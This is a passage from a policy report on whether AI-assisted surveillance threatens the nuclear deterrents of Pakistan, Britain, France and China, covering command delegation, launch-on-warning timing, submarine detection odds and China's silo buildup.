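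Crews would therefore have to operate close to the fighting. Indian aircraft and armed drones would hunt them, and Ahmed expects India to try to destroy such batteries before they fire. Permission to fire might arrive after the crews had been killed or the Indian tanks had moved on, or might not arrive at all if the radio failed. NATO faced the same difficulty with its battlefield nuclear weapons in Germany, and Ahmed thinks it made them credible partly by giving field commanders advance permission to fire.

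Several Pakistani experts have also linked Nasr to the delegation of firing authority. Naeem Salik, who used to work on arms control at the Strategic Plans Division, warned that Nasr could force a rethink of central control and lead to predelegation. Feroz Khan, who held the same post, wrote that Pakistan would choose battle effectiveness over centralised control if it had to pick one. Zafar Nawaz Jaspal, an academic in Islamabad, thinks field commanders ought to have the authority. All three know the subject well, but they are reasoning from NATO's experience and the weapon's purpose, and none has produced an order or exercise showing that delegation has happened.

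Pakistani officials flatly deny that they will place Nasr in forward positions ahead of time or let field commanders decide on its use. Each weapon reportedly has a Pakistani-built lock that opens with a twelve-character code. The National Command Authority holds the codes and would send one to the corps or division commander only after deciding to fire. Ahmed, writing in 2016, also found no sign that Pakistan had reorganised its army to fight a nuclear battle.

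The evidence for central control is more direct than the evidence for delegation, but it comes almost entirely from the people with the most reason to claim it. Even if their account of peacetime is true, a code lock prevents delegation only while the codes stay in the capital. Leaders who expected to lose contact with their forces could send the codes out in advance. That would take minutes and leave nothing for a satellite to photograph, so India and outside researchers might not know.

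The number of warheads needed to stop a tank attack gives Pakistan a good reason to keep central control of its Nasr missiles. By one calculation that Ahmed cites, destroying a force of 500 well-spaced tanks would take about 100 warheads of 15 kilotons each. By another, 37 would be enough to cripple an armoured division. Even the lower figure is more than a fifth of Pakistan's arsenal, and the weapons might explode on Pakistani soil. Pakistan could not fight this way for long, so Nasr is more useful as a threat to start a nuclear war than as a means of winning a battle. A government that wants to fire one or two missiles as a warning does not need to give dozens of officers permission to fire theirs.

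Pakistan could also hit an invading army from farther back. The garrison at Gujranwala is about 60 kilometres from India, so a Nasr fired from the base could reach troops who crossed the border nearby, though the base is an obvious target. Ahmed suggests that longer-range missiles could hit the same battlefield by flying a steeper path or shutting off their engines early. One of them, the Abdali, has had an official range of 450 kilometres since a test in May 2025. Crews that don't have to follow the front line are less likely to be overrun or lose contact, so their government is under less pressure to delegate the authority to fire.

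### Why Pakistan can't wait for a warning

Launch on warning would, in theory, let Pakistan leave its missiles in their garrisons, but the distances make it nearly impossible. If one ignores air resistance, the curve of the Earth and the time the engine burns, a ballistic missile on its most efficient path covers a distance R in a time

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{2R}{g}}$$

where g is the acceleration due to gravity.

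| Distance | Approximate flight time |
|---|---|
| 150 km | 2.9 minutes |
| 300 km | 4.1 minutes |
| 500 km | 5.3 minutes |
| 1,000 km | 7.5 minutes |

Real flights take somewhat longer, though an attacker can shorten them by firing on a flatter path. The 300-kilometre case would fit an Indian launcher and a Pakistani headquarters each about 150 kilometres from the border. If radar needs a minute to detect and track the missile, and a crew needs two minutes to receive the code and fire, one minute remains to wake the prime minister, rule out an error and decide whether to begin a nuclear war. Nobody on the ground would know whether the missile was nuclear or conventional until it exploded.

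Any system fast enough to work would need assembled warheads on raised or nearly raised missiles, with the codes already in the hands of the crews. Pakistan would have to give up separate storage and central control every day to gain a minute or two in a war. The BrahMos cruise missile that India accidentally fired into Pakistan in 2022 shows the risk. Pakistani officers could wait to see where it landed because no plan required them to fire before then. A faster computer could shorten detection, but it couldn't lengthen the missile's flight, and it would also send false alarms to the crews sooner.

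### A chain of four states

Pakistan's fears depend partly on decisions in Washington and Beijing. Sood describes three loosely linked rivalries, between the United States and China, China and India, and India and Pakistan. The United States has never said that it accepts vulnerability to Chinese retaliation, so China worries about an American disarming strike, with missile defences to stop any weapons that survived, and builds more weapons. India adds to its own arsenal to deter China as well as Pakistan, and those additions feed Pakistan's fears, even though each government can honestly describe its programme as defensive.

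The sizes of the arsenals show how much of this pressure gets through. The figures for 2024 and 2025 are SIPRI estimates that Rabia Akhtar reproduces, and those for 2026 come from SIPRI's latest table:

| Usable warheads in January | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,708 | 3,700 | 3,700 |
| China | 500 | 600 | 620 |
| India | 172 | 180 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | 170 |

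China added 120 warheads in two years, India 18 and Pakistan none. Two years is a short period, and some of the change may reflect better estimates. Still, the effect on warhead numbers seems to weaken from China to India to Pakistan. Pakistan may be responding in ways that the table doesn't include, such as multiple-warhead missiles and better shelters. Rabia Akhtar denies that the global arms race shapes Pakistan's forces directly but accepts that it could do so through India.

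Influence also runs back up the chain in places. Pakistan builds its newest fighter jointly with China, and Sood regards Pakistan as a convenient proxy for China that keeps India busy. Indian planners therefore can't treat the two threats as separate. The rivalry between India and Pakistan would continue even if China stopped its buildup, because the Kashmir dispute and Pakistan's weaker conventional forces would remain.

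A claim about AI could affect Pakistan through the same chain of reactions, even if nobody had made any claim about Pakistan itself. If China came to believe that American software could find its mobile missiles, it might build more of them and keep more ready to fire. India would then want better missiles and surveillance, and Pakistan would have to consider how India could use them against Pakistani garrisons.

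### What both sides did in May 2025

The four days of fighting in May 2025 tested much of this reasoning. Indian missiles hit bases associated with Pakistan's nuclear forces, which should have given Pakistan a strong reason to disperse. No nuclear deployment is known to have followed. Kristensen and colleagues cite Clary's judgement that open nuclear signalling was lower than in many earlier crises between India and Pakistan. This is quite strong evidence that Pakistani leaders don't turn to their nuclear weapons whenever a base is attacked. It is weaker evidence that nothing moved, because a well-hidden dispersal would leave no public trace.

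Pakistan's nuclear signalling was limited. On 3 May, before India's first strikes, it tested the Abdali missile, which it has said can carry nuclear warheads. On 10 May news agencies reported that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority. The defence minister played this down and then said no meeting had taken place. Rabia Akhtar treats the absence of a meeting as deliberate restraint. Tasleem (2026), in *How the bomb failed to deliver security in Pakistan*, is less reassured, because the reports alone brought nuclear command into public discussion at the worst moment and left less room for mistakes.

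In 2019, by contrast, Pakistan convened its nuclear command authority after an Indian air raid, and an official hinted that this was a nuclear signal. Mike Pompeo, then the American secretary of state, later wrote that the two countries had come close to nuclear war. Sood thinks that Indian and Pakistani leaders have been considerably more careful than such accounts suggest. Pompeo was describing his own part in preventing a catastrophe, which is a reason to discount his account somewhat. But Sood's argument relies on six crises that ended well, which could happen even if the risk in each was fairly high. If each crisis had a 10% chance of going nuclear, all six would still end safely about half the time.

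Since then Pakistan has put more effort into conventional weapons. In August 2025 it announced an Army Rocket Force Command, which handles only conventional missiles and has its own chain of command. Tasleem explains that during the fighting, Pakistan had to worry that India might mistake any missile for the start of a nuclear attack. Part of the appeal of a separate force is that it lets Pakistan strike back without involving its nuclear units.

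Tasleem also suggests a domestic motive for the restraint, because battlefield success brings the generals more credit than a bomb that scientists built and a civilian government tested. On the first anniversary of the fighting, military displays filled Islamabad's streets, but none included a nuclear-capable missile. The restraint might not survive a conventional defeat if it comes from domestic politics.

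Kristensen and colleagues expect Pakistan's nuclear stockpile to level off once the country completes its current programmes, unless India, whose stockpile is still growing, greatly enlarges its arsenal or its conventional forces. They estimate that Pakistan makes enough material for 14 to 27 new warheads a year, so it could build faster.

### What might help

Experts most often propose better communication as the remedy. Senior officers in the two armies already have a line to each other, and they used it to arrange the 2025 ceasefire, though it took American pressure as well. Rabia Akhtar wants several channels that stay open in a crisis, including unofficial ones between experts.

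A hotline works best when both governments want the same fact known. If a missile goes off course, the country that fired it urgently wants to explain, and the other has good reason to listen. A hotline works much less well for dispersal, because if a Pakistani general says that his launchers are moving only for protection, India cannot tell from the call whether that is true. The two prime ministers talked by telephone during the Kargil conflict of 1999, when soldiers from Pakistan had crossed into Indian-held mountains. Pakistan's prime minister denied that his army was involved, and India soon learned that it was.

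If Pakistan's rocket force has its own garrisons and types of truck, Indian analysts can see for themselves that a departing convoy is conventional, and Pakistan can respond to a raid without causing a nuclear alarm. But India also learns which trucks are nuclear. At present an Indian planner may have to treat every dual-use launcher as nuclear, and separating them would shorten his list of targets. This disadvantage grows as Indian software gets better at telling vehicles apart. Separation is probably still worthwhile for the short-range missiles, which Pakistan is most likely to use and India is most likely to misread. Pakistan has more reason to keep the longer-range launchers, on which its retaliation depends, mixed with lookalikes.

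Pakistan could also make launcher movements less alarming by making them more often in peacetime. If a few launchers without warheads left their garrisons every week, a departure in a crisis would stand out less, and some launchers would always be away from the known bases. The warheads would stay in guarded storage, so they would be no easier to steal. Pakistan would still have to take the warheads to the launchers in an emergency, and India would watch the storage sites instead of the garrisons.

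The rocket force might do the most good by making Nasr unnecessary. If conventional missiles can stop an Indian brigade, Pakistan does not need to send nuclear weapons to the front or decide who may fire them there. India would still have reason to worry, because accurate conventional missiles that can hit its brigades may also be able to hit the airfields and launchers of its nuclear force.

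## Britain and France: deterrents that rest on a few submarines

A Pakistani launcher is most exposed before it leaves its garrison. Britain and France avoid that problem by always keeping at least one missile submarine at sea with warheads already on its missiles, so neither has to move weapons in a crisis to be able to retaliate. But their ability to retaliate may depend on that one submarine. If an enemy sank it and destroyed the others in port, Britain would have no nuclear weapons left to fire, and France would have only the missiles its aircraft carry.

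### One boat at sea

Britain and France each have four missile submarines. Keeping one on patrol usually takes at least three, and the fourth allows for long refits. Lord Coaker, a British defence minister, told the House of Lords in January that Britain had kept up its patrols for over 56 years (Hansard, 2026). France began its patrols in 1972.

| | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| Usable warheads, January 2026 (SIPRI) | 225 | 290 |
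| Submarines | Four Vanguard class | Four Triomphant class |
| Missile | Trident II D5, American-built | M51.3, French-built, range about 10,000 km |
| Other nuclear forces of its own | None since 1998 | Missiles on air force and navy Rafale jets |
| Next submarines | Four Dreadnought class, from the early 2030s | New class, the first to sail in 2036 |
| Next weapons | Astraea warhead | M51.4 submarine missile and ASN4G air-launched missile, around 2035 |

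Most of these details come from two official guides, the UK government's *The UK's nuclear deterrent* and the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *La dissuasion nucléaire française*. The replacements are expensive. Britain is spending £15 billion on its warhead programme during the current parliament. In July it also released £8.4 billion for the submarine force, some of it for Dreadnought, but this was not new money (Barton, 2026, *UK government releases tranche of existing funding for Dreadnought submarines*).

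With one boat at sea, N in the first section's formula is 1, so the chance of losing the whole hidden force is p, the chance that the enemy can find and destroy that boat. If p is 36%, the force is as vulnerable as 20 mobile launchers that each have a 95% chance of being found and destroyed. A lone submarine therefore has to be far harder to find than a truck-mounted launcher. If it is, a small improvement in the enemy's sensors does limited harm. Raising p from 1% to 5% adds four percentage points to the risk of losing the force, whereas raising it from 95% to 99% for each of the 20 launchers more than doubles the 36% risk of losing them all. A second boat at sea would help a great deal, because an attacker with a 10% chance against each boat would have only a 1% chance of destroying both.

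That calculation again assumes that failures are independent. All of Britain's submarines carry the same missile and use the same base on the Clyde, in Scotland. Britain's test launches in 2016 and 2024 both failed. Although the American navy has fired the same missile successfully many times, a hidden fault in British equipment could affect every boat at once.

Keeping even one boat at sea has become a strain for Britain. The Royal Navy (2026) announced that a Vanguard-class submarine had come home on 18 April. Forces News' *Record-breakers* reports that it had been away for a record 205 days, whereas French patrols usually last about ten weeks. UK Defence Journal's *The crisis behind Britain’s record-breaking submarine patrols* attributes the long patrols to slow maintenance, since the other boats have to cover for one that is stuck in refit. A mechanical breakdown, which requires no action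 by an enemy, is a more ordinary threat to the British deterrent than AI.

### Noise and false alarms

Radar and light barely penetrate seawater, so navies mainly hunt submarines by sound. Passive sonar only listens, while active sonar sends out a pulse and picks up the echo. The submarine can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can hear the echo, so it has time to turn away.

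Other sensors are used to look for physical traces. The steel in a missile submarine, which can be about 170 metres long, slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but only nearby. The submarine's turbulent wake can also disturb the water's temperature and, in some conditions, the surface. Radar satellites have detected such surface effects, but in *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) found no available evidence that these satellites could reliably search for and track submarines moving slowly at great depth in the open ocean.

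AI could help by recognising faint patterns in these signals and combining them. Software might notice that a weak sound, a magnetic disturbance and a possible wake all lie along one plausible track, even though none of them would justify an alert alone. It could also steer underwater drones towards the track. *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real* (Kallenborn, 2019) bases its case for worry partly on such drones, which could search in groups and carry different sensors to reduce false alarms.

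False alarms are the main difficulty. A sensor has to distinguish submarines from background noise repeatedly, and Stefanick notes that a large search may involve millions of these decisions an hour. If each of 1,000 sensors made a million decisions an hour and wrongly reported a submarine once per million decisions, the network would produce 24,000 false alarms a day while looking for one submarine. Less sensitive software would produce fewer false alarms but miss more submarines.

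Combining sensors eases the trade-off between false alarms and missed submarines but doesn't remove it. If two sensors each give a false alarm once in a thousand decisions, and their errors are independent, both will give one at the same time only once in a million. But if each detects a real submarine half the time, both will detect it only a quarter of the time. Good software can do better by weighing the strength of each signal instead of requiring both sensors to agree, but it can't recover a sound that faded into the noise before reaching the sensor. Longer strings of microphones and longer listening times help, but changes in the ocean blur the signal.

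The defender can also confuse an enemy by using drones to play recordings of a submarine and jammers to drown out real sounds. Kallenborn also suggests corrupting the data on which the enemy trains its software. Submarines are getting quieter and shipping is making the sea louder, and Stefanick reports that the range at which passive sonar can detect a submarine appears to be shrinking. In 2009 the British *Vanguard* and the French *Triomphant* collided in the Atlantic, which suggests that each is hard to hear even at very close range.

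### Sweeping the ocean or waiting outside the port

An attacker could search the whole area where a submarine might be, or detect it as it leaves port and follow it. AI would help with both, but searching the whole area is a far larger task.

A moving submarine may wander into water that the searchers have already checked, so covering the whole area once doesn't guarantee finding it. If the searchers sweep a total area S, overlaps included, within an ocean area A, the standard formula for a random search gives the chance of detection as

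$$P=1-e^{-S/A}$$

Sweeping an area equal to the whole ocean area gives a 63% chance of finding a submarine, and a 95% chance takes three times as much searching. If each drone hears everything within five kilometres, which is a generous assumption, and travels at ten kilometres an hour, it sweeps 2,400 square kilometres a day. One drone would need more than eleven years to reach the 63% chance in ten million square kilometres of the Atlantic. A thousand drones would need about four days, or twelve to thirteen for the 95% chance.

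A rich country could plausibly deploy a thousand drones, which gives some support to Pimpale's view that the obstacle is cost. But the estimate leaves out false alarms, and the drones would need power and a way to report without revealing themselves. They would also have to keep tracking the submarine after finding it, because a position reported twelve days before an attack is useless.

Following a submarine from port avoids most of this problem. The table shows how quickly the problem grows once searchers lose contact with a submarine moving at ten kilometres an hour.

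| Time since last contact | Area where it could be | Time for ten drones to sweep that area once |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 11,000 km² | 11 hours |
| 1 day | 181,000 km² | 7.5 days |
| 3 days | 1.6 million km² | 68 days |
| 7 days | 8.9 million km² | About a year |

*Illustrative figures for open water. A coastline would reduce the area.*

The search area keeps growing, and after the first two hours it grows faster than ten drones can sweep it, so the pursuer must be in the right place when the submarine sails. British submarines leave through the Firth of Clyde and French ones through the narrow entrance to the harbour at Brest, where satellites or people on shore can see them go. The *Sunday Times* reported in April 2025 that British forces had found Russian sensors in the seas around Britain, and that officials suspected Russia of using them to gather intelligence on the Vanguard submarines.

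However, the submarines' owner has the advantage close to home. Britain's Astute-class attack submarines help protect the missile boats, and Britain can maintain sensors and drones in its own waters much more easily than Russia can do so secretly. Divers or robots can inspect a hull for tracking devices before the submarine dives. If a device's signal were strong enough for an enemy to follow, the submarine's own side could probably detect it too.

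Russia would also have to keep track of a submarine after finding it. Suppose Russia had a 20% chance of starting to trail each boat as it left port, and then a 5% chance of losing it on each following day. Over a 90-day patrol, Russia would know where the boat was about 4% of the time. With 205-day patrols, the figure would fall to about 2%, because boats would leave port less often. Very long patrols are hard on crews and machinery, but they make trailing from port less useful.

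### Twenty years, or fewer

Stefanick concludes that missile submarines should remain reliable for "the next 20 years and beyond", for two main reasons. Searching for and tracking a submarine involves so many uncertain steps that a defender can disrupt the process in many ways. The same improvements in sensors and drones that help the searcher will also help countries guard their own submarines, and he expects protection to improve faster than the threat.

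He studied American, Russian and Chinese submarines, so his conclusion may not fully apply to Britain and France. Like American submarines, which he thinks are the hardest to find, theirs hide in the open ocean rather than in defended waters near home. But part of his argument is that an attacker could not be confident of destroying an entire fleet, which is less reassuring for a country with one submarine at sea than for a country with several. An enemy that found one American boat by luck would still face the others, but finding Britain's one boat at sea could be enough to disarm the country.

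Pimpale is much less optimistic. He argues that AI-assisted research could make submarines findable by the mid-2030s, and that an attacker who struck in peacetime would know the location of nearly every target except a handful of submarines at sea. Against Britain, the targets could be as few as one submarine and a few fixed sites. Kallenborn makes the more modest claim that AI might open brief windows in which an attacker knew enough to strike. Neither shows that anyone has this ability now. A team at the Australian National University led by Roger Bradbury judged in *Transparent Oceans?* (2020) that the seas would probably become transparent by the 2050s, which could be true even if Stefanick is right about the next twenty years.

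The Cold War is a reason not to dismiss these warnings. At times the United States could follow a large share of the Soviet missile submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. For years the Soviet navy did not realize how exposed they were. But tracking them took a very large effort. Stefanick counts 57 American attack submarines in the Atlantic in 1985, more than the United States now has worldwide.

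No public test has shown AI tracking a quiet missile submarine across an open ocean, but that is only moderately reassuring, because a navy that succeeded would have strong reasons to keep it secret. A sudden sweep of the Atlantic to find the submarines looks unlikely to work in the next decade or two. Detecting one particular submarine as it leaves port is more plausible. The submarines' ability to stay hidden is most doubtful over the very long term. The Vanguard class has already served for over thirty years, and if the Dreadnoughts and their French counterparts last as long, they will still need to avoid detection in the 2060s.

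### Why the exposure is only partial

Britain and France mainly fear an attack by Russia, which Pimpale thinks has no significant AI industry and will have to rely on foreign models some years behind the best. AI alone wouldn't enable Russia to find a submarine. It would also need sensors in the right waters and vessels quiet enough to follow the submarine. The vessels may be the easiest of these requirements to meet. Stefanick quotes an American commander who called Russia's newest attack submarines nearly as quiet as America's.

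China could supply Russia with better software, and Pimpale estimates that the United States was only about seven months ahead of China in AI. In the speech that changed French nuclear policy, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République* (2026), Macron described Russia as extremely dependent on China and warned that France could no longer treat threats in isolation. He was speaking about adversaries in general and did not mention AI. But if China wanted to help Russia, it could probably hand over software more easily than submarines.

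Britain and France also gain protection from their alliances with each other and with the United States. An attacker who disarmed Britain would still have to consider American and French retaliation. In 1995 Britain and France declared that they could not imagine a threat to the vital interests of one that did not also threaten those of the other, and in July 2025 they agreed that their nuclear forces could be coordinated. If each country had one submarine at sea, and Russia had a 10% chance of destroying each submarine, its chance of destroying both would be 1%, as long as no single failure exposed them both. The second submarine adds to deterrence only if Russia believes that one country would retaliate for an attack on the other.

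British and French leaders can also check a claim about AI better than most owners of small arsenals can. They have attack submarines, sonar specialists and their own AI researchers, so they can use their best sensors to hunt their own missile submarines. French missile submarine crews serve first on attack submarines, where they encounter both allied and rival navies. Such a test could expose a good deal of exaggeration, though it would not reveal a secret sensor that nobody in London or Paris had thought of.

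### If Washington claimed to have nullified every deterrent

If an American president announced that AI had made every other country's nuclear weapons useless, he would presumably have Russia and China in mind. But a system that could find any submarine and stop any missile would also work against allies. Britain and France would not expect the United States to attack them, but they would have to ask how much independence their weapons still gave them.

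This would affect Britain differently from France, because Britain depends on the United States for its missiles. It bought Trident under a sales agreement that dates from 1963, and its missiles come from a pool shared with the American navy and serviced in Georgia. The British government insists that the force is fully independent in operation and that only the prime minister can authorise its use. Even if that is true of a submarine already on patrol, Britain may be unable to maintain the force alone. In 2014 the Trident Commission, a cross-party British inquiry, judged that without American cooperation the force would probably last for months rather than years.

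An American claim to have nullified all deterrents would therefore add to Britain's existing dependence on the United States. If Britain believed the claim, it might decide to rely on American technology for protection and spend less on its own submarines. That would save money but leave it with a weaker deterrent of its own if a later president withdrew the protection. It might instead worry that Russia would eventually copy or steal the American methods. It would then want American help to hide its submarines, and Washington could ask for something in return.

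France makes its own submarines, missiles and warheads, so the United States can't cut off its supplies. But if American sensors could track French submarines, the submarines' safety would depend partly on the United States keeping their positions secret. France built its bomb to avoid relying on other countries, so it would find this hard to accept even from a friendly American government.

The French Ministry of the Armed Forces calls any hope of a technological shield illusory and maintains that the sword will always beat it. The ministry builds France's weapons, so its view is to be expected, and its argument is about stopping missiles, not finding submarines. Macron was less dismissive of shields in his speech. He mentioned the planned American one, Golden Dome, in the same passage as Russian and Chinese defences, though he thanked the United States for its part in defending Europe.

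The most dangerous effect on Britain and France might come from Russia's reaction. If Russian leaders believed the American claim, they might commit more firmly to launch on warning or disperse weapons at the first sign of a crisis. British and French bases would be among their likely targets, so both countries could be in greater danger even if their submarines were as well hidden as before.

### The letters in the safe

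Britain prepared for a decapitation strike, an attack that destroys its government, long before anyone worried about AI. Each new prime minister handwrites four identical "letters of last resort", one for each submarine, telling the captain what to do after such an attack. Each crew locks its copy in a safe. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, the options include retaliating, holding fire, leaving the decision to the captain and placing the submarine under an ally's command. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

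This is a form of predelegation, since the captain may have to act without a living superior, and the letter may leave the decision to him. An enemy who killed the prime minister still wouldn't know whether Britain would retaliate, because nobody else knows what the letter says.

The arrangement would be much more dangerous on a missile truck in North Korea, because a submarine can stay hidden while its captain tries several channels over several days. One of the checks is reportedly whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. Using the earlier figures for a North Korean commander, one silent link raises the suspected chance of a strike from 1% to about 8%. Three independent silent channels would raise the captain's estimate to 88%, but if the third one answers, the estimate is only about 8%.

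A captain who thought an enemy was following his submarine might feel unable to wait for the second and third checks. Better submarine detection, or a convincing claim of it, could therefore make the letters of last resort riskier even if their instructions stayed the same.

France has published no equivalent. Its defence ministry describes hardened command centres and duplicate communications, and says that only the president can order nuclear use. It has not publicly named anyone who would give the order if the president were dead. This secrecy may make a decapitation strike harder to plan, but it also means outsiders cannot judge how well the system would cope with one.

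### Britain's higher ceiling and American bombs

In 2021 Britain dropped a plan to cut its stockpile to 180 warheads and set a new ceiling of 260. The Federation of American Scientists' *British Defense Review Ends Nuclear Reductions Era* (2021) called this the first such increase by a Western nuclear state since the Cold War. The government also stopped publishing how many warheads and missiles it had deployed. The new ceiling is still far below the peak of about 500 warheads in the 1970s, a figure from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *UK's Nuclear Inventory* (2020).

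The government's review attributed the change to a worsening security environment, including new technological and doctrinal threats, but did not attribute the ceiling to AI. Ben Wallace, then defence secretary, pointed to Russia's investment in missile defence. That fits the decision better than AI does, because extra warheads help a submarine's missiles get through defences but don't make the submarine harder to find. If Russian defences stopped 90% of arriving warheads, four out of 40 would get through, or six out of 60.

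The ceiling also doesn't commit Britain to building that many warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *Delays, Deferment, and Continuous At-Sea Deterrence* says the timetable for any increase is unknown, and suggests that Britain must have kept some retired warheads or their parts. Five years after the announcement, SIPRI still estimates that Britain has 225 warheads.

In June 2025 Britain said it would buy at least twelve F-35A jets that can carry nuclear bombs. They will fly from Marham, in eastern England, as part of NATO's nuclear mission, giving the air force a nuclear role for the first time since 1998. But the bombs will be American and stay under American control, so the jets won't give Britain a second deterrent of its own. If Britain lost its submarine at sea, it could use the jets for nuclear retaliation only with Washington's consent.

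British ministers refer to technology when they explain nuclear policy. Doughty (2026), a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament in February that "advances in disruptive technologies" had increased nuclear risks, along with Russian aggression and rivalry among the major powers. He may well have had AI in mind, among other technologies, but he did not name it or connect it with submarines.

### Macron's archipelago

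On 2 March 2026, at a missile submarine base in Brittany, Macron said he had ordered an increase in the number of French warheads. The increase will be the first since 1992, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Macron says France will allow temporary deployment of nuclear-armed jets* (2026). He did not give a target number and said France would no longer publish figures for its arsenal. France had previously announced a limit of 300 warheads, and Chatham House's *Macron’s nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) puts the stockpile before the increase at about 290.

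France may not be able to expand its arsenal quickly. It has dismantled the plants that made its weapons-grade uranium and plutonium, so new warheads must use material it already has. The 80 retired warheads that SIPRI counts are one possible source.

Macron gave four reasons for the increase: "the evolution of the defences of our competitors", the emergence of regional powers, possible coordination between adversaries, and the risks of proliferation (translation by Atlas News, 2026). The defence ministry's guide also mentions more complex threats and expected improvements in missile defence. Neither mentions AI or suggests that anyone is close to finding French submarines. As in Britain, the extra warheads are a response to fears that too few missiles would get through missile defences, or that France might have to deter several enemies at once.

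The second part of the announcement, which is more relevant to survivability, is that France will let its nuclear-armed aircraft deploy temporarily to allied countries. OSW's *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026) lists Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Sweden as possible hosts, and distinguishes these visits from permanently stationing weapons there. Norway has since shown interest too. Macron compared the plan to submarines disappearing into the oceans, and said that scattering aircraft across Europe like an "archipelago" would complicate an enemy's calculations.

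France's nuclear squadrons now operate mainly from three French air bases. An attacker could target all three in advance, although the aircraft can also use other airfields in France. Once some of the aircraft might be in Poland or Sweden, an attacker would have to watch many more runways and strike several NATO members to be sure of destroying them all. Dispersing the aircraft this way gives France some insurance if its submarine at sea were lost. It would help against better surveillance of any kind, including surveillance that uses AI, but the French government justifies it by the need for strategic depth and closer ties with its allies.

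Sending French aircraft east would not give anyone else the authority to fire, unlike moving a Pakistani battery near the front. Macron ruled out sharing the decision, and a pilot can turn back until the president gives the final order. But an aircraft on a Polish runway is much easier to see than a submarine, and it is closer to Russian missiles than an aircraft in central France. If France sent its jets east during a crisis to keep them safe, Russia might think it was preparing to attack.

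## China: how a small arsenal became a larger one on quicker alert

In 2020, the Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 200s, which this report counts as a small arsenal. China now has about 620 warheads, roughly three times as many, while Britain and France are adding warheads slowly, if at all. China's buildup shows what a government with money, land and time can do about a vulnerable force, and how much of that North Korea or Pakistan could copy.

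### From storage to silos

For decades China kept a small, secretive force aimed at cities and held at low readiness, as Ellis describes in *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China* (2025). Some scholars think China had no credible deterrent against the United States until about 2010, according to Pimpale. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the steps in the change since then.

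| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 2006 | First solid-fuelled ICBM on a truck, the DF-31 |
| 2014 | First missile with several warheads, the DF-5B |
| 2018 | Bombers regain a nuclear role; China has 18 launchers for the DF-26, a regional missile |
| 2020 | Work begins on three silo fields in the northern deserts |
| 2021 | Researchers find the fields in satellite images; submarines begin "near-continuous" patrols |
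| 2025 | About 300 DF-26 launchers; more than 100 of the new silos loaded, according to the Pentagon |

The three fields have 120, 110 and 90 silos, with the silos spaced about three kilometres apart. China is also building 30 silos for older liquid-fuelled missiles, which brings the total to 350, more than the number of silo-based ICBMs Russia has. China doesn't yet have missiles for all of them. The Pentagon counts 550 Chinese ICBM launchers of all kinds but only 400 missiles.

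The warhead total is less certain than the number of silos. Kristensen and colleagues get a total above 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos, although they have seen no widespread loading in commercial satellite images. American forecasts have been too high before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency expected China to have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it expected over 460 by 2020, about twice the real number. The Pentagon now forecasts more than 1,000 by 2030. Reaching 1,000 from 620 would take about 95 new warheads a year, but SIPRI's estimate rose by only 20 during 2025.

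China's submarines have improved less than its land forces. All six missile submarines are noisy by American and Russian standards. Their newest missile has a range of about 10,000 kilometres, so it can reach the north-western United States from China's northern waters but not from the South China Sea, near their main base. On 8 March 2026, satellite images showed all six in port or at the shipyard. Because China sometimes has no missile submarines at sea, it can't rely on one hidden submarine as Britain does.

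### Why China is building

Although silos can't move, they can still make sense for a government that fears accurate missiles, because destroying hundreds of them would take so many warheads. If an attacker aimed three warheads at each of the 320 desert silos, and each warhead had a 90% chance of success, it would have about a 73% chance of destroying them all. The attack would use 960 warheads, more than half of those the United States has deployed, and might waste many of them on empty silos. Silos also don't depend on concealment. A government that doubted whether its trucks could stay hidden from American satellites would have good reason to add missiles that rely on numbers and quick launch. In addition, the desert fields are out of range of American conventional cruise missiles.

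Chinese strategists' own writings support this explanation. *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (Fravel, Hiim and Trøan, 2023) studies Chinese-language debates about the country's security and nuclear strategy. A security dilemma arises when one state's precautions look like threats to another. The paper calls this one "entangled" because it involves both conventional and nuclear weapons, so an American missile meant for a conventional war can also make China fear for its nuclear deterrent. In an essay that Sukin and Mukherjee introduce in *Navigating the New Nuclear Map*, Nicola Leveringhaus similarly attributes the build-up to fear of American missile defence and conventional counterforce, combined with the concentration of power under Xi Jinping.

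Leveringhaus also finds that China's community of nuclear experts has shrunk and lost influence, which weakens any study that relies on their writings. In Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*, Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, similarly warns that many top officials and experts do not know the government's strategy. The experts' writings are good evidence of the worries in Beijing, but weaker evidence of why Xi approved hundreds of silos.

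Zhao puts more weight on politics. *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao, 2024) separates the technical reasons for the build-up from the political ones. According to Semafor's summary of his later essay, Chinese leaders came to believe that apparent weakness was inviting American assertiveness, and that a bigger arsenal would shake Washington's confidence in its dominance. This political explanation helps explain why China has built so much without ever defining the "minimum" force it says it needs, but it is hard to test because almost any increase would fit it.

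A third explanation is Taiwan. The Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) describes a Chinese military goal called "strategic counterbalance", which likely requires enough nuclear and other strategic power to limit American involvement in a war. It bases this on Chinese military writings, which present counterbalance as a way for the weaker side to offset the stronger side's advantages. The DF-26 suits this purpose well because it can reach American bases on Guam. But China would want much the same long-range missiles whether it meant to attack Taiwan under their protection or only to survive an American first strike, so its intentions can't be inferred from the missiles alone.

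Kakihara (2026) sorts scholarship on the build-up into four schools, which overlap a good deal: assured retaliation, a nuclear shield for regional wars, great-power politics, and the security dilemma. Kristensen and colleagues doubt that any single event or issue caused the build-up, and they list national prestige and improvements in Russian and Indian forces, as well as American ones, among the likely motives. Fear of American weapons seems to better explain the kind of force China chose, especially the early-warning system, while political ambition may better explain the force's size.

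Work on the silos began in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release, so current claims about AI can't have started China's buildup or its move to quicker alert. But if China built the silos partly because it feared American surveillance, software that improves surveillance is a reason to continue.

### Half an hour to decide

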